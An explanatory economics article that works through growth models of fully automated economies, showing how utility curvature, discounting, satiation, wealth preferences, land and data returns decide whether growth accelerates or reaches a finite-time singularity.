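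People would choose growth of at least 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, only if the curvature of their utility function, η, is 1.2 or less. This means that after their income rises tenfold, an extra dollar must still be worth at least 6% of what it is worth to them now. With η = 2, it would be worth 1%. Better technology relaxes this requirement. If 100 machines could build 74 more in a year instead of 50, people with η = 2 would choose 30% growth.

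At the other end, people with a curvature (η) of 18 would choose the 2% growth that rich countries have had historically, even though machines could do all the work. In the abstract of their survey, Trammell and Korinek call it a robust finding that fully automating production would "dramatically raise the growth rate". In Korinek and Suh's calibration, this holds for a wide range of curvatures, but at an η of 10 people would choose only 3.6% growth, less than double the historical rate.

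When machines yield 40% a year, growth depends mostly on η, and the discount rate ρ has a much smaller proportional effect than it has in an ordinary economy. With η at 2, reducing ρ from 4% to 1% raises growth from 18% to 19.5%. If the return on capital were 5%, the same reduction would quadruple growth, from 0.5% to 2%.

Korinek and Suh mislabel η as the EIS, which matters for anyone who redoes these calculations. Acemoglu's lecture slides contain the same mistake in their statement of the balanced-growth result. A reader who took the label literally would read η = 2 as an EIS of 2, which means a curvature of 0.5. The formulas would then give growth of 72% a year and an impossible saving rate of 164% of output.

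### When total utility is infinite

The saving rate is impossible because the formulas don't describe an optimal path when curvature is too low. At η = 0.9 they give 40% growth and a saving rate of exactly 100%, which means people would have to save everything forever in order to consume more later.

The reason is that the total people are trying to maximise has become infinite. On a path where consumption grows at g, isoelastic utility contains the term c^(1−η), which changes at the rate (1 − η) × g a year. Discounting reduces the weight on it by ρ a year. The total over all future years is finite only if discounting is faster:

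ρ > (1 − η) × g.

When η is above 1, any growing path meets this condition, because utility then has an upper limit. When η is 1, utility grows in a straight line, and any positive discount rate is enough. When η is below 1 utility has no limit, and rapid growth can outrun discounting. Inserting the growth formula for the AK economy turns the condition into

η > 1 − ρ/r,

which is 1 − 0.04/0.4 = 0.9 in Korinek and Suh's calibration. The threshold rises towards 1 if people are more patient or machines more productive. With ρ at 1% it is 0.975.

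Acemoglu gives the condition for a growing population as ρ − n > (1 − η) × g, where n is the population growth rate. Equivalently, the interest rate must exceed the growth rate of total output. Modellers often satisfy this condition by assumption. Chilarescu (2025), in *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth*, finds the same condition in an economy with physical capital and education, then assumes curvature above 1 "without loss of generality". This assumption does lose some generality, because in Korinek and Suh's economy an optimal path still exists at a curvature of 0.95, with 38% growth and a saving rate of 96%.

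Suppose η = 0.5, which is below the threshold, and people consume a fixed percentage of their capital each year. If they consume 30%, capital grows at 10% a year and utility at 5%. With a 4% discount rate, discounted utility rises by 1% a year, so its total is infinite. The total is also infinite if they consume 10% or 1%, so total discounted utility does not rank these plans.

If the world had a known end date, a best plan would exist. With 50 years to go, people would start by consuming about 36 billionths of their capital per year and raise consumption by 72% annually. With 100 years to go, they would start at a level almost ten million times lower. The further away the end date, the more consumption the best plan postpones, and in the limit of no end date, people would never consume at all.

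This problem appears in the results of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares the gains from AI-driven growth with the risk of catastrophe for various growth rates, discount rates and curvatures. At a curvature of 0.7, its results table gives a number only where the discount rate is more than 0.3 times the AI growth rate, which is the condition for finite utility. With 20% growth, for example, a discount rate of 5% is too low, because 0.3 × 20% is 6%. Cells that fail the condition read "TAI", for transformative AI, except at a discount rate of 0.2%, where the whole column reads "not defined". This is presumably because ordinary growth of around 2% is then enough to make utility infinite without AI. None of this happens when curvature is 1 or above.

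In their model of data-driven growth, Farboodi and colleagues define a path as optimal if its discounted utility is infinite. This convention is legitimate, since no other path can have a larger total, but it is very generous. In the example with η = 0.5, consuming 30% of capital each year and consuming 1% are both optimal in this sense. So is a path on which people throw away half of their consumer goods every year, because total utility is still infinite. Proving that an explosive path is optimal by this definition therefore gives little reason to think people would prefer it to the alternatives.

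### Ranking infinite totals with the overtaking criterion

The overtaking criterion is a finer way to compare such paths. According to HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed it separately in 1965, and David Gale refined it in 1967. It compares total utility up to some date T, which is always finite, rather than over an infinite future. One path is better than another if its total is higher from some date on.

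The overtaking criterion was designed for planners who, like Ramsey, refuse to discount the future. Suppose ρ is 0 and η is 2 in Korinek and Suh's economy. The best path then has 20% growth and 60% saving, and total utility is finite because each year's utility, −1/c, approaches zero quickly. Adding 5 to every year's utility doesn't change people's preferences, but it makes the total infinite on every path where consumption grows. The overtaking criterion compares the paths' total utility up to each date T, so the added 5s cancel and the ranking doesn't change.

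Ramsey solved the same problem by adding up how far each year falls short of the highest possible utility, which he called bliss. That works when utility has an upper limit and people approach it fast enough. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and without discounting it requires a saving rate of 100% in the AK economy. A planner who, like Ramsey, rejects discounting can therefore find a best path in this economy only if curvature is above 1.

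The overtaking criterion cannot rank every pair of paths. HET Website gives the example of one path with yearly utilities of 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 and so on, and another with 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4 and so on. The first path's running total is ahead after every odd year and behind after every even year, so neither path overtakes the other for good.

It may also fail to identify a best path. *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* (1976) proves, under general convexity assumptions, that best paths exist without discounting and that they approach an optimal steady state. The AK economy has no steady state because the return on capital never falls. When η is 0.9 or less, it has no best path even under the overtaking criterion.

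To see why, suppose a best path existed. It would have to satisfy the Euler equation, since otherwise people could move some consumption between two years and raise their total utility without changing any later year. With η at 0.5, the Euler equation makes consumption grow at 72% a year, while capital cannot grow faster than 40%. However little people consume at the start, they eventually use up all their capital. With η at exactly 0.9, consumption grows at 40% and the capital still runs out, only later. If people instead consume a fixed percentage of their capital, they can continue forever, but a lower percentage would always give more total utility eventually.

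## Testing accelerating growth: when households would stop saving

In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, 100 machines can always build 50 more in a year. Better technology would raise that number, and Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on raising it once machines can do all the work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell explains why with the example of an economy that has 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, where making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient.

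If A, the output of one machine, keeps rising, the interest rate rises with it. Savers then have a stronger reason each year to postpone consumption, but they are also richer each year and may care less about having more. The Euler equation weighs the two effects. Trammell and Korinek ignore depreciation here, so the interest rate is simply A:

consumption growth = (A − ρ) / η(c).

### Why saving cannot fall fast enough

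In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek argue that growth must accelerate if curvature is constant.

1. Let R_t be what one unit invested today is worth after t years. The Euler equation between today and year t is then c₀^(−η) = e^(−ρt) × R_t × c_t^(−η).

2. Solving for consumption gives c_t/c₀ = (e^(−ρt) × R_t)^(1/η).

3. If A grows at a constant rate g_A from a starting value A₀, savings compound at an ever-higher interest rate, and R_t = exp[(A₀/g_A) × (e^(g_A × t) − 1)]. Growth of this kind, with time in an exponent inside another exponent, is called double-exponential.

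4. Raising R_t to the power 1/η makes the numbers smaller but leaves the path double-exponential, and discounting is too weak to change that.

The argument also holds if curvature varies but never exceeds some maximum, because growth is then always at least (A − ρ) divided by that maximum.

Suppose A starts at 0.10 and rises 3% a year, the discount rate is 2%, and curvature is 2. A reaches 0.45 after 50 years and 2.0 after 100, so consumption growth rises from 4% a year to 21% and then 99%. Consumption is about 200 times its starting level after 50 years and about 2×10¹³ times after 100. All figures in this example are new calculations, not taken from Trammell and Korinek.

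Higher curvature postpones the acceleration. Growth passes 30% a year after 61 years if η is 2, and after 114 years if η is 10. Doubling η delays reaching any given growth rate by about 23 years, the time A takes to double.

The saving rate on this path follows from comparing the growth of output with the growth of consumption. If people save a share s of output, capital grows at sA. Output, which is A times capital, grows at g_A + sA. Consumption must grow at the same rate as output if s settles down, so

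g_A + sA = (A − ρ)/η, which gives s = 1/η − (g_A + ρ/η)/A.

The last term shrinks towards zero as A rises, so the saving rate tends to 1/η. In the example, people save 20% of output at the start, 42% after 50 years and 48% after 100, approaching 50%. With η at 10, the saving rate would approach only 10%. Growth would still accelerate, because A rises without limit and so does a tenth of it. For growth to hold steady, the saving rate would have to keep falling about as fast as A rises.

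When η is 1, meaning utility is logarithmic, the formula gives a saving rate of 100% in the limit. Households always consume a share ρ of their capital, here 2% a year, while the output of that capital keeps rising. Their total utility is also infinite in this example, because the logarithm of consumption eventually grows at 3% a year, faster than the 2% discount rate. Total utility is finite only if ρ exceeds g_A, whereas with a constant interest rate any positive discount rate is enough.

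### Which preferences stop the acceleration

Trammell and Korinek note that growth need not accelerate if curvature rises without limit, and "sufficiently quickly", as people get richer. By the Euler equation, consumption growth is roughly A/η(c), where η(c) is curvature, so growth stays bounded only if curvature eventually rises about as fast as A. Curvature rises only because consumption does, so whether it keeps up with A depends on how strongly it responds to consumption.

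Suppose curvature is proportional to log c. Consumption growth multiplied by log c must then be proportional to A. Since consumption growth is the yearly increase in log c, this product is half the yearly increase in (log c)². In the long run, (log c)² therefore grows at the same rate as A, while log c and consumption growth both rise at half that rate, so growth still accelerates without limit. If curvature is instead proportional to the square or cube of log c, consumption growth rises at only a third or a quarter of A's growth rate, but still without limit.

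Now suppose curvature is proportional to c^κ, where κ is a positive constant. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, curvature grows at κ × g. This keeps pace with A when

g = g_A / κ.

Growth settles at that rate instead of accelerating. With A rising 3% a year, long-run growth is 6% if κ is 0.5 and 1.5% if κ is 2. If κ fell towards zero as people got richer, growth would accelerate again.

Exponential utility is the case κ = 1, because its curvature is γ × c. Consumption then grows at the same rate as A in the long run. When A was constant, these households' consumption growth rate fell towards zero, so the steady 3% growth here comes entirely from improving machines.

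The table compares five households in the example economy, all of which start with a curvature of 2 and 4% growth. It shows consumption as a multiple of each household's own starting level, which differs slightly between households even when they own the same capital.

| How curvature changes | Curvature after 100 years | Consumption after 50 years | Consumption after 100 years | Growth in year 100 | Long-run growth |
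|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2 | 200 | 2×10¹³ | 99% | Rises without limit |
| Rises by 1 with each tenfold rise in consumption | 7.6 | 43 | 380,000 | 26% | Rises without limit |
| Proportional to the square root of consumption (κ = 0.5) | 33 | 13 | 270 | 6.1% | 6% |
| Proportional to consumption (exponential utility) | 64 | 6 | 32 | 3.1% | 3% |
| Proportional to the square of consumption (κ = 2) | 125 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

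After 50 years, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 1/40,000 of its starting value to every household in the table. The return on saving determines this figure, because households keep postponing consumption until its value has fallen that far. To reach that point, consumption must rise 200-fold with constant curvature and sixfold with exponential utility.

The household with exponential utility practically stops saving: it saves 7% of output at the start, 0.8% after 50 years and 0.06% after 100. Its capital grows by only about half in a century and approaches a ceiling, while each machine becomes 20 times as productive. When κ is above 1, people eventually start consuming their capital, because a smaller stock of better machines can produce all they want to consume.

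However, growth can keep accelerating while the saving rate falls. The household in the second row saves 15% at the start, 19% after 50 years and 11% after 100. Its saving rate then keeps falling towards zero, but more slowly than A rises, so growth keeps speeding up.

### An upper limit on utility is not enough

Growth need not slow down even if there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone. The household in the first row has the utility function −1/c, which can never rise above zero. After 50 years it has closed 99.5% of the gap between its starting utility and zero, and it still saves 42% of its output.

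It behaves this way because halving the remaining gap always requires consumption to double. Doubling takes about 17 years at the first year's growth rate and about three years at year 50's. People with exponential utility can halve the gap by adding a fixed amount of consumption, about a third of what they started with. Once they are rich, that is a tiny percentage increase, so they have little reason to save for more.

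If curvature rises without limit, utility must have an upper limit, because curvature that stays well above 1 is enough to bound it. But bounded utility doesn't require rising curvature, since −1/c never exceeds 0 and has a constant curvature of 2. Arguing that satiation will prevent accelerating growth therefore requires showing that curvature keeps rising, roughly as a power of consumption. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, accept that a fixed set of goods can provide only limited utility, but they see new goods as central to rising utility, which is one reason curvature might not rise.

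### Households that keep saving

So far, everyone in the economy has had the same preferences. Imas illustrates satiation with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners eat fish and coconuts, and each owner wants ten of each per day. When machines replace the workers, the workers have no income, and the owners together want only 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, so most stand idle and nobody builds more.

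In a numerical version of this argument, automation cuts workers' share of income from 60% to 5%, and output falls by almost half. Imas then allows the owners to invest what they do not consume. Keeping output at its old level would require investment to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%, which Imas considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable ways to invest. Interest rates would have to fall to encourage that much investment, and might not be able to fall far enough.

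An economy in which machines build machines has those profitable uses, because extra saving earns a return of A, and A is rising. In the example above, households with a constant curvature of 2 would choose an investment share near 50%. Output would stagnate only if the owners wanted nothing more, now or later, and Imas doubts that people ever become fully satisfied.

Even if most owners of capital had all they wanted, Trammell's argument about inequality suggests that growth could still accelerate. Heavy saving used to limit the growth of savers' own fortunes, because extra capital lowered interest rates and raised wages. Once machines replace workers, extra capital no longer does either, and people who persistently save more than others own an ever larger share of wealth.

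In the example economy, suppose households with exponential utility own 99% of the capital at the start and households with a constant curvature of 2 own the other 1%. With no taxes or gifts between the groups, the second group owns half of all capital after about 54 years and 99% after about 70. Total output then grows almost as it would without the first group. The first group delays the acceleration by some decades but does not prevent it, and its own consumption still rises.

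People may keep saving for reasons other than a wish to consume more. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among those who start out richest, save the most and commit their heirs to saving, for example through family trusts. Charitable foundations could also grow quickly, because United States law generally requires them to spend only 5% of their assets a year, which would barely slow their growth if capital earned several times that. If everyone saves at the same rate, nearly all wealth eventually belongs to those whose attitude to risk leads them to invest roughly as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy called the Kelly rule.

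This argument is about what markets would produce. It does not show that accelerating growth is best for the satisfied majority, and governments could interrupt the process. Trammell suggests a minimum spending rate for individuals as one way to stop heavy savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Such a rule, or a tax on capital, would also lower growth directly, since capital drives growth in this economy.

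Some people may want wealth for its own sake, for status or power or to leave to their children. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* adds a second utility function, v(w), for the wealth w that a household holds. The Euler equation becomes

consumption growth = [r − ρ + v′(w)/u′(c)] / η(c).

The new term is the amount of consumption a household would give up each year to hold one more unit of wealth, and it works like extra interest.

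When the utility functions for consumption and wealth each have constant curvature, how much households consume depends on which curvature is higher. If it is higher for consumption, the value of extra wealth falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption, and the share of their wealth that households consume shrinks towards zero as they get richer. With a curvature of 2 for consumption and 1 for wealth, consumption rises with the square root of wealth, so a household that becomes 100 times as wealthy consumes only ten times as much. If the curvature is higher for wealth, the desire for wealth stops mattering among the very rich.

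Real saving behaviour fits the case in which the value of wealth falls more slowly. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others, even at the very top, which is hard to reproduce in standard models. In the paper's calibrated model, saving rates rise steeply with wealth, but without a preference for wealth, the richest households in the same model spend more than their income. Returns in that model fluctuate without an upward trend, so the paper does not test an economy like the one here. Its mechanism would still apply, so people could be satisfied with their consumption and still go on building machines. Total output would accelerate even if little of it became consumer goods. For such people, the transversality condition no longer rules out wealth that nobody consumes, because they value holding it.

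### Saving across generations

Differences between savers can also reduce growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which people live for two periods. The young work and invest half of their wages. The old spend both the returns and the capital itself, leaving nothing to their children.

Capital can serve either as ordinary equipment or as robots that replace workers. If robots become four times as productive, the return on capital doubles and the wage halves. The young then invest half as much, so when they are old they earn twice the return on half the capital, which is the same total as before. Because wages are lower, total output falls. As robots keep improving, output declines towards a fixed positive level instead of accelerating.

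People in this model have logarithmic utility, with a constant curvature of 1, and save optimally over their own lives. Growth fails to accelerate because nobody saves for longer than one lifetime. Trammell and Korinek's argument about the Euler equation assumes savers who plan across generations, either because they care about their descendants or belong to a lasting institution.

Whether such savers will own enough capital is an empirical question. Trammell and Korinek point out that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than people who live mainly on wages. A shift of income towards capital should then raise saving, whereas it lowers saving in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model. Trammell also expects parents to pass on more of their wealth while they are alive, since children could no longer build up savings from wages.

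### Land turns acceleration into steady growth

Machines need space, energy and minerals as well as other machines. Trammell and Korinek group these fixed resources as land and assume that land always earns a constant share of output. If everything else earns a share α, a 1% rise in the number of machines raises output by α%. Returns to capital therefore diminish slightly, and better technology produces steady growth instead of acceleration.

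If people save a constant share of output, capital grows as fast as output in the long run. Output growth g is then the growth of technology plus α times itself:

g = g_A + α × g, so g = g_A / (1 − α).

Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income. If capital earns 95% after automation (α = 0.95), output grows 20 times as fast as technology, so a 1% annual improvement in technology gives 20% growth. Before automation, when capital earns about a third of income, the same improvement gives about 1.5%. In a calibrated model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Trammell and Korinek also summarise, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year once capital is productive enough to use as robots. Hanson assumes that the productivity of capital doubles every two years.

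A constant saving rate is consistent with constant curvature η, because the interest rate now settles at ρ + η × g. With 20% growth, ρ at 2% and η at 2, that is 42% a year, and people save 45% of output, ignoring depreciation. If η is 4, they save 23% and growth is still 20%. Technology and land fix the long-run growth rate here, and the level of η affects only how much capital people hold.

Rising curvature still matters a great deal, though. If curvature is proportional to c^κ, people accept steady growth only while the interest rate keeps rising at κ × g. The interest rate is proportional to output per unit of capital, so capital must grow more slowly than output, at (1 − κ) × g. The growth equation becomes

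g = g_A / [1 − α × (1 − κ)].

With the same 1% improvement in technology, growth is 20% when curvature is constant, 1.9% when κ is 0.5, and 1% under exponential utility. Under exponential utility, people stop adding to their capital, so cheap, self-replicating machines contribute almost nothing to long-run growth. If curvature is proportional to log c, growth still approaches 20%, but slowly.

Land could also constrain growth much more than these formulas allow. If machines cannot replace land at all, its share of income eventually rises towards 100%, and growth stops unless people find ways to use land more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to happen soon. Natural resources' share of income is not noticeably rising, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

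## Testing growth that becomes infinite in finite time

If machines become 3% more productive every year whatever people do, growth accelerates but output stays finite at every date. Output can become infinite at a finite date if growth itself makes machines more productive. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call accelerating growth a "Type I" explosion and a finite-time singularity a "Type II" explosion. Their basic example of Type II is a technology level A that rises by A^(1+φ) a year. Its growth rate, A^φ, rises with A if φ is positive, and A becomes infinite after

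1 / (φ × initial growth rate) years.

If growth starts at 2% a year, it becomes infinite after 50 years when φ is 1, as in the earlier example, after 100 years when φ is 0.5, and after 500 years when φ is 0.1. The examples assume that people save a fixed share of output, so the results don't show whether anyone would choose such a path. Farboodi and colleagues address that question by deriving saving from a utility function.

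### A singularity that savers would choose

Once machines do nearly all the work in Farboodi and colleagues' model, output is D^b × K, where D is the stock of data, K is capital and b (η in their paper) measures the returns to data. In Proposition 7, they state that households with isoelastic utility, whose curvature they write as θ, have a feasible and optimal path on which consumption and output become infinite by some finite date T. They prove this by guessing a saving rate and then checking it.

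1. Suppose the saving rate settles at some positive level s. As in the proof of Lemma A.4, their result about saving floors, the capital stock then approaches s times the data stock.

2. Data and capital therefore both grow at the rate s × D^b. Output grows faster, at (1 + b) × s × D^b, because it rises with both.

3. The return on capital is D^b, which eventually dwarfs depreciation and the discount rate. By the Euler equation, consumption growth approaches D^b/η.

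4. If the saving rate is constant, consumption must grow as fast as output. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

s = 1 / ((1 + b) × η).

5. This rate is above zero, so Lemma A.4 guarantees that output becomes infinite at a finite date.

If b is 0.5 and η is 2, people save a third of their output, compared with 56% in Korinek and Suh's economy, where output grows only 18% a year. People can save less here because new data raises output even without new capital. The proof shows that one such path exists, but not that every market path ends this way.

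Near T, output growth depends only on b and the time left. If b is 0.5, the annual growth rate is three divided by the number of years left, which is 100% three years before T and 300% one year before. Preferences determine when T arrives. When the return on capital reaches 100% a year, T is about 3 × η years away, or six years if η is 2 and 12 years if η is 4. A higher η delays the singularity, but no constant η prevents it.

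### What "optimal" means when consumption becomes infinite

Farboodi and colleagues count a path as optimal if it has infinite discounted utility, or if it is feasible and satisfies both the Euler equation and the transversality condition. Their proof uses infinite utility when η is 1 or less, and the two conditions when η is above 1.

The model's equations stop at T, so total utility depends partly on what one assumes about the years afterwards. Before T, consumption is proportional to 1/(T − t)^((1+b)/b), or 1/(T − t)³ when b is 0.5. The total utility from that consumption is finite only if η is above 1/(1 + b), which is two thirds in this example. When η equals 1/(1 + b), the formula for the saving rate reaches 100%. So whenever the formula gives a saving rate below 100%, utility before T is finite. If η is between two thirds and 1, the infinite utility comes entirely from the years after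 T, when people are assumed to go on consuming infinite amounts.

On that assumption, every path that reaches the singularity has infinite utility when η is 1 or less, so the definition counts them all as optimal, however long they take. Suppose an economy that saves a third of its output is ten years from T. If it saved 1% and held correspondingly less capital, with the same data, it would be more than 300 years away. The test is even weaker for a single household. Interest rates rise so quickly near T that one dollar left in savings grows without limit, so a household could save a dollar, waste everything else it owns, and still pass.

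*A note on first-order and transversality conditions in infinite-horizon continuous-time optimal control* (Bosi, Desmarchelier and Pham, 2026) uses the usual, stricter definition, which requires total utility to be finite and at least as high as on any other path, so a path with infinite utility is not a solution. The overtaking criterion doesn't help either, because it compares totals up to ever later dates, and both totals are infinite after T. Counting utility only up to T would make the totals finite, but it would favor paths that stall just short of T, because people could then enjoy enormous consumption for many more years.

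None of these problems arises if η is above 1. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, utility then has a ceiling of 1/(η − 1), if utility is set to zero at a consumption of one. The ceiling is 1 when η is 2 and 10 when η is 1.1. When consumption is infinite after T, utility equals the ceiling, so total utility is finite and a better path has a higher total.

### Does the transversality condition work at T?

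Farboodi and colleagues state the transversality condition as a limit when time goes to infinity, but their path reaches infinite output at T. The natural replacement is to take the limit as t approaches T:

e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t) × K_t → 0 as t → T.

If b is 0.5 and η is 2, the value of a unit of capital falls with the sixth power of the time left, while the capital stock rises with the inverse square. Their product falls with the fourth power, so the path passes the test. More generally, the path passes for any η above 1/(1 + b).

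A proof by Bosi and colleagues shows why this is the right replacement. It compares a path that satisfies the Euler equation with any other plan the household could afford. Up to any date t, the other plan's total utility exceeds the original path's by at most the value of the capital the household still holds on the original path, which is the expression above. Bosi and colleagues let t go to infinity, but the same inequality holds as t approaches T. Under the replacement condition, therefore, no other plan has given more total utility by T. If η is above 1, no plan can exceed the utility ceiling after T either, so the original path is optimal for the household.

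The condition also rules out saving too much. Suppose a household initially consumes 1% less than is optimal and then follows the Euler equation. Its extra savings grow as the inverse sixth power of the time left, which exactly offsets the fall in the value of each unit. The total value of the extra savings therefore approaches a positive number, and the household reaches T with wealth it should have spent.

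A simpler rule for problems with a fixed end date requires an extra unit of capital to be worth nothing at the end. The wasteful household satisfies this rule because its consumption also goes to infinity. *Value Functions and Optimality Conditions for Nonconvex Variational Problems* (2018) explains that this rule doesn't automatically carry over to problems with an infinite future either.

### What a planner would choose

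A planner would count the data that each household's saving generates for everyone else. But because doubling both data and capital more than doubles output, the planner's problem is not concave, and the Euler and transversality conditions are not enough to identify the best path.

In *Optimum Saving with Economies of Scale* (1975), Dixit, Mirrlees and Stern solved a problem of this kind without discounting. In their economy, people save until they can afford a project, and larger projects yield more output per unit invested. If η is constant and above 1, the best plan is to save a share 1/η of output and to make each project raise output by the same percentage. If η is 2 and doubling a project's size quadruples the output it adds, their equations imply that each project raises output by about 72% and takes 24% less time to save for than the one before. If saving for the first project takes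 ten years, output becomes infinite after about 42 years. Total utility is finite, and they prove that a best path exists.

The same approach gives a saving rate for a planner in Farboodi and colleagues' economy, a case they do not solve:

s = 1 / ((1 + b) × η − b).

With b = 0.5 and η = 2, the planner saves 40% of output and households save a third. The planner's path is only a candidate for the best path, because the conditions used to derive it are necessary but not sufficient. The table uses b = 0.5 and ignores depreciation and discounting, which become negligible near T.

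| Curvature (η) | Households' saving rate | Planner's saving rate | Years to T in the market, once capital returns 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83% | None below 100% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 67% | None below 100% | 3 |
| 1.2 | 56% | 77% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 6 |
| 4 | 17% | 18% | 12 |

The gap between households and the planner is large when the curvature η is near 1 and almost disappears when η is 4. As η falls towards 1, the ceiling on utility rises without limit, and the planner accepts almost any sacrifice to reach T sooner. At η = 1 or below, no saving rate under 100% is high enough for the planner.

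### Preferences that prevent the singularity

Farboodi and colleagues consider only constant curvature. If curvature rises with consumption, their production equations and the Euler equation can give a different outcome.

Exponential utility, whose curvature is proportional to consumption, removes the singularity. Consumption rises each year by an amount proportional to the return on capital, D^b. People save a shrinking share of output and eventually consume nearly all of it, so the data stock D grows each year by roughly the amount they consume. With b at 0.5, consumption eventually rises with the cube of time, so its growth rate is three divided by the number of years elapsed, or about 3% after a century and 1.5% after two.

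With exponential utility, the Euler equation also allows a path on which output becomes infinite at a finite time T. On that path people save nearly everything, and their consumption rises only with the logarithm of 1/(T − t). The path fails the transversality condition at T because the value of their unspent wealth never shrinks to zero.

More generally, suppose curvature is proportional to c^κ. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if κ is smaller than b. If κ equals b, growth settles at a constant rate, and if κ is larger, growth falls toward zero. When b is 0.5, the borderline case is curvature proportional to the square root of consumption. Curvature proportional to log c rises more slowly than any power of c, so it delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it.

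This requirement is stricter than in an economy where technology improves at a fixed pace, because there any positive κ is enough to stop growth from accelerating. When production itself improves the machines, people's interest in further consumption has to fade faster than the machines improve.

### Physical limits and the meaning of T

Dixit and colleagues advised being "circumspect" about a production function that gives infinite output in finite time. They also proved that a simple condition rules this out. If no investment ever adds more than k units of yearly output per unit invested, output cannot grow at a rate above k. The machines in Farboodi and colleagues' model violate this condition because D^b rises without limit. If output per machine had a maximum, the model's economy would eventually grow at a constant rate, like the AK economy.

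Aghion and colleagues give reasons to expect such limits. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits how much further they can improve. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. An AI system could therefore become extremely intelligent without output becoming infinite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) similarly derives ceilings on the rate at which AI capability can improve from power supply, memory and bandwidth.

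Such limits would change the path only shortly before T. Trammell and Korinek's comparison of energy use with sunlight implies that people could use about 5,000 times as much energy as they do now before using it as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. If energy use rises in proportion to output, an economy with b at 0.5 that is ten years from T and growing 30% a year would reach this limit about seven months before T. If people also learned to produce 1,000 times as much output per unit of energy, it would reach the limit three weeks before T. T is therefore best read as roughly the date when growth reaches physical limits, and a projection of T gives little information about how high output will be.

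A limit on output also removes the problem of infinite utility. If consumption levels off, total discounted utility is finite for any η, so no path can count as optimal just because its utility is infinite. The height of the limit matters more when curvature (η) is lower. If η is 2, a 5,000-fold rise in consumption closes 99.98% of the gap between people's starting utility and its upper bound. If η is 1.1, the same rise closes only 57%, and if η is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound. For people with η near or below 1, how much to sacrifice for faster growth therefore depends on where growth would eventually stop, which a model with infinite output leaves out.

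## Replacing one consumption good with many

The checks so far treat consumption as one good, so a person who becomes 5,000 times richer consumes 5,000 times as much of the same thing. But people who get richer buy different things, including things that did not exist before. This changes how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls and weakens the connection between how well off people are and how fast measured output grows.

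### When many goods behave like one

To calculate real GDP growth, statisticians average the growth rates of all goods, weighting each by its share of spending. If a good makes up 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. The examples below ignore saving, so output equals consumption.

A single good c can stand in for many goods if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, which means that rich and poor divide their budgets across goods in the same proportions. If someone with such preferences prefers one basket to another, they also prefer ten of the first to ten of the second. Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* why real growth equals growth in a utility index U under these preferences.

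1. If preferences are homothetic, economists can choose the index so that doubling every quantity doubles U.

2. Shoppers buy each good until its price is proportional to U_i, the amount that one more unit adds to the index. Good i's share of spending is therefore U_i × x_i divided by the sum of U_j × x_j over all goods, where x is the quantity.

3. Because doubling every quantity doubles U, that sum equals U itself.

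4. Good i's contribution to growth is its share times its growth rate, which is U_i × (increase in x_i) / U. Added over all goods, these contributions equal the percentage increase in U.

Suppose U is the square root of the product of food and music. Everyone then spends half their budget on each. If food grows 5% a year and music 1%, both GDP and U grow 3%.

The index only ranks baskets, so doubling U need not make people twice as well off. In the earlier checks, c plays the role of U, and the utility function u(c) determines how much an increase in c is worth.

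Nobody's preferences are exactly homothetic. A starving person spends a much larger share of their budget on food than a billionaire does. When preferences are non-homothetic, or differ between people, an increase in one good can change the weight of another, so measured growth depends on the order in which goods improve, and higher real GDP doesn't necessarily mean higher utility.

### Food and string quartets

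Trammell's simplest example is an economy that at first produces only food, whose quantity grows 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose quantity, after the first performances, grows 1% a year. Total utility is the sum of the utility from food and from quartets, and each good can provide only a limited amount:

u(x) = ū + (x + x̄)^(1−θ) / (1 − θ), with θ above 1.

Here ū is the most utility the good can provide, and x̄ is a constant that makes utility zero when people consume none of the good. People soon get most of the utility food can provide, while extra quartets remain valuable. Spending therefore shifts to quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

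The table gives a numerical example with ū = 1 and θ = 2, which reduces the formula to x/(1 + x). In year 0, people consume 10 units of food and 1 of quartets.

| Year | Share of spending on quartets | GDP growth a year | Utility | Utility if nobody had invented quartets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 2.0% | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.5% | 1.51 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.1% | 1.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 1.0% | 1.73 | 1.00 |

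Over the century, real GDP rises about 3.5-fold with quartets and 130-fold without them, although people eat the same amount of food in both cases. Banning quartets would therefore raise GDP growth even though it would make everyone worse off.

The example also shows that GDP depends on the path. If people gave up quartets in year 100, they would have exactly what the other economy has, a lot of food and nothing else. Yet their real GDP, already far lower than the other economy's, would fall further.

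Trammell and Jones get the same slowdown when workers can move between farming and playing music. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which spending drifts towards goods whose productivity grows slowly. People usually cite it as a reason incomplete automation would limit growth. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that new goods can have this effect even when automation is complete.

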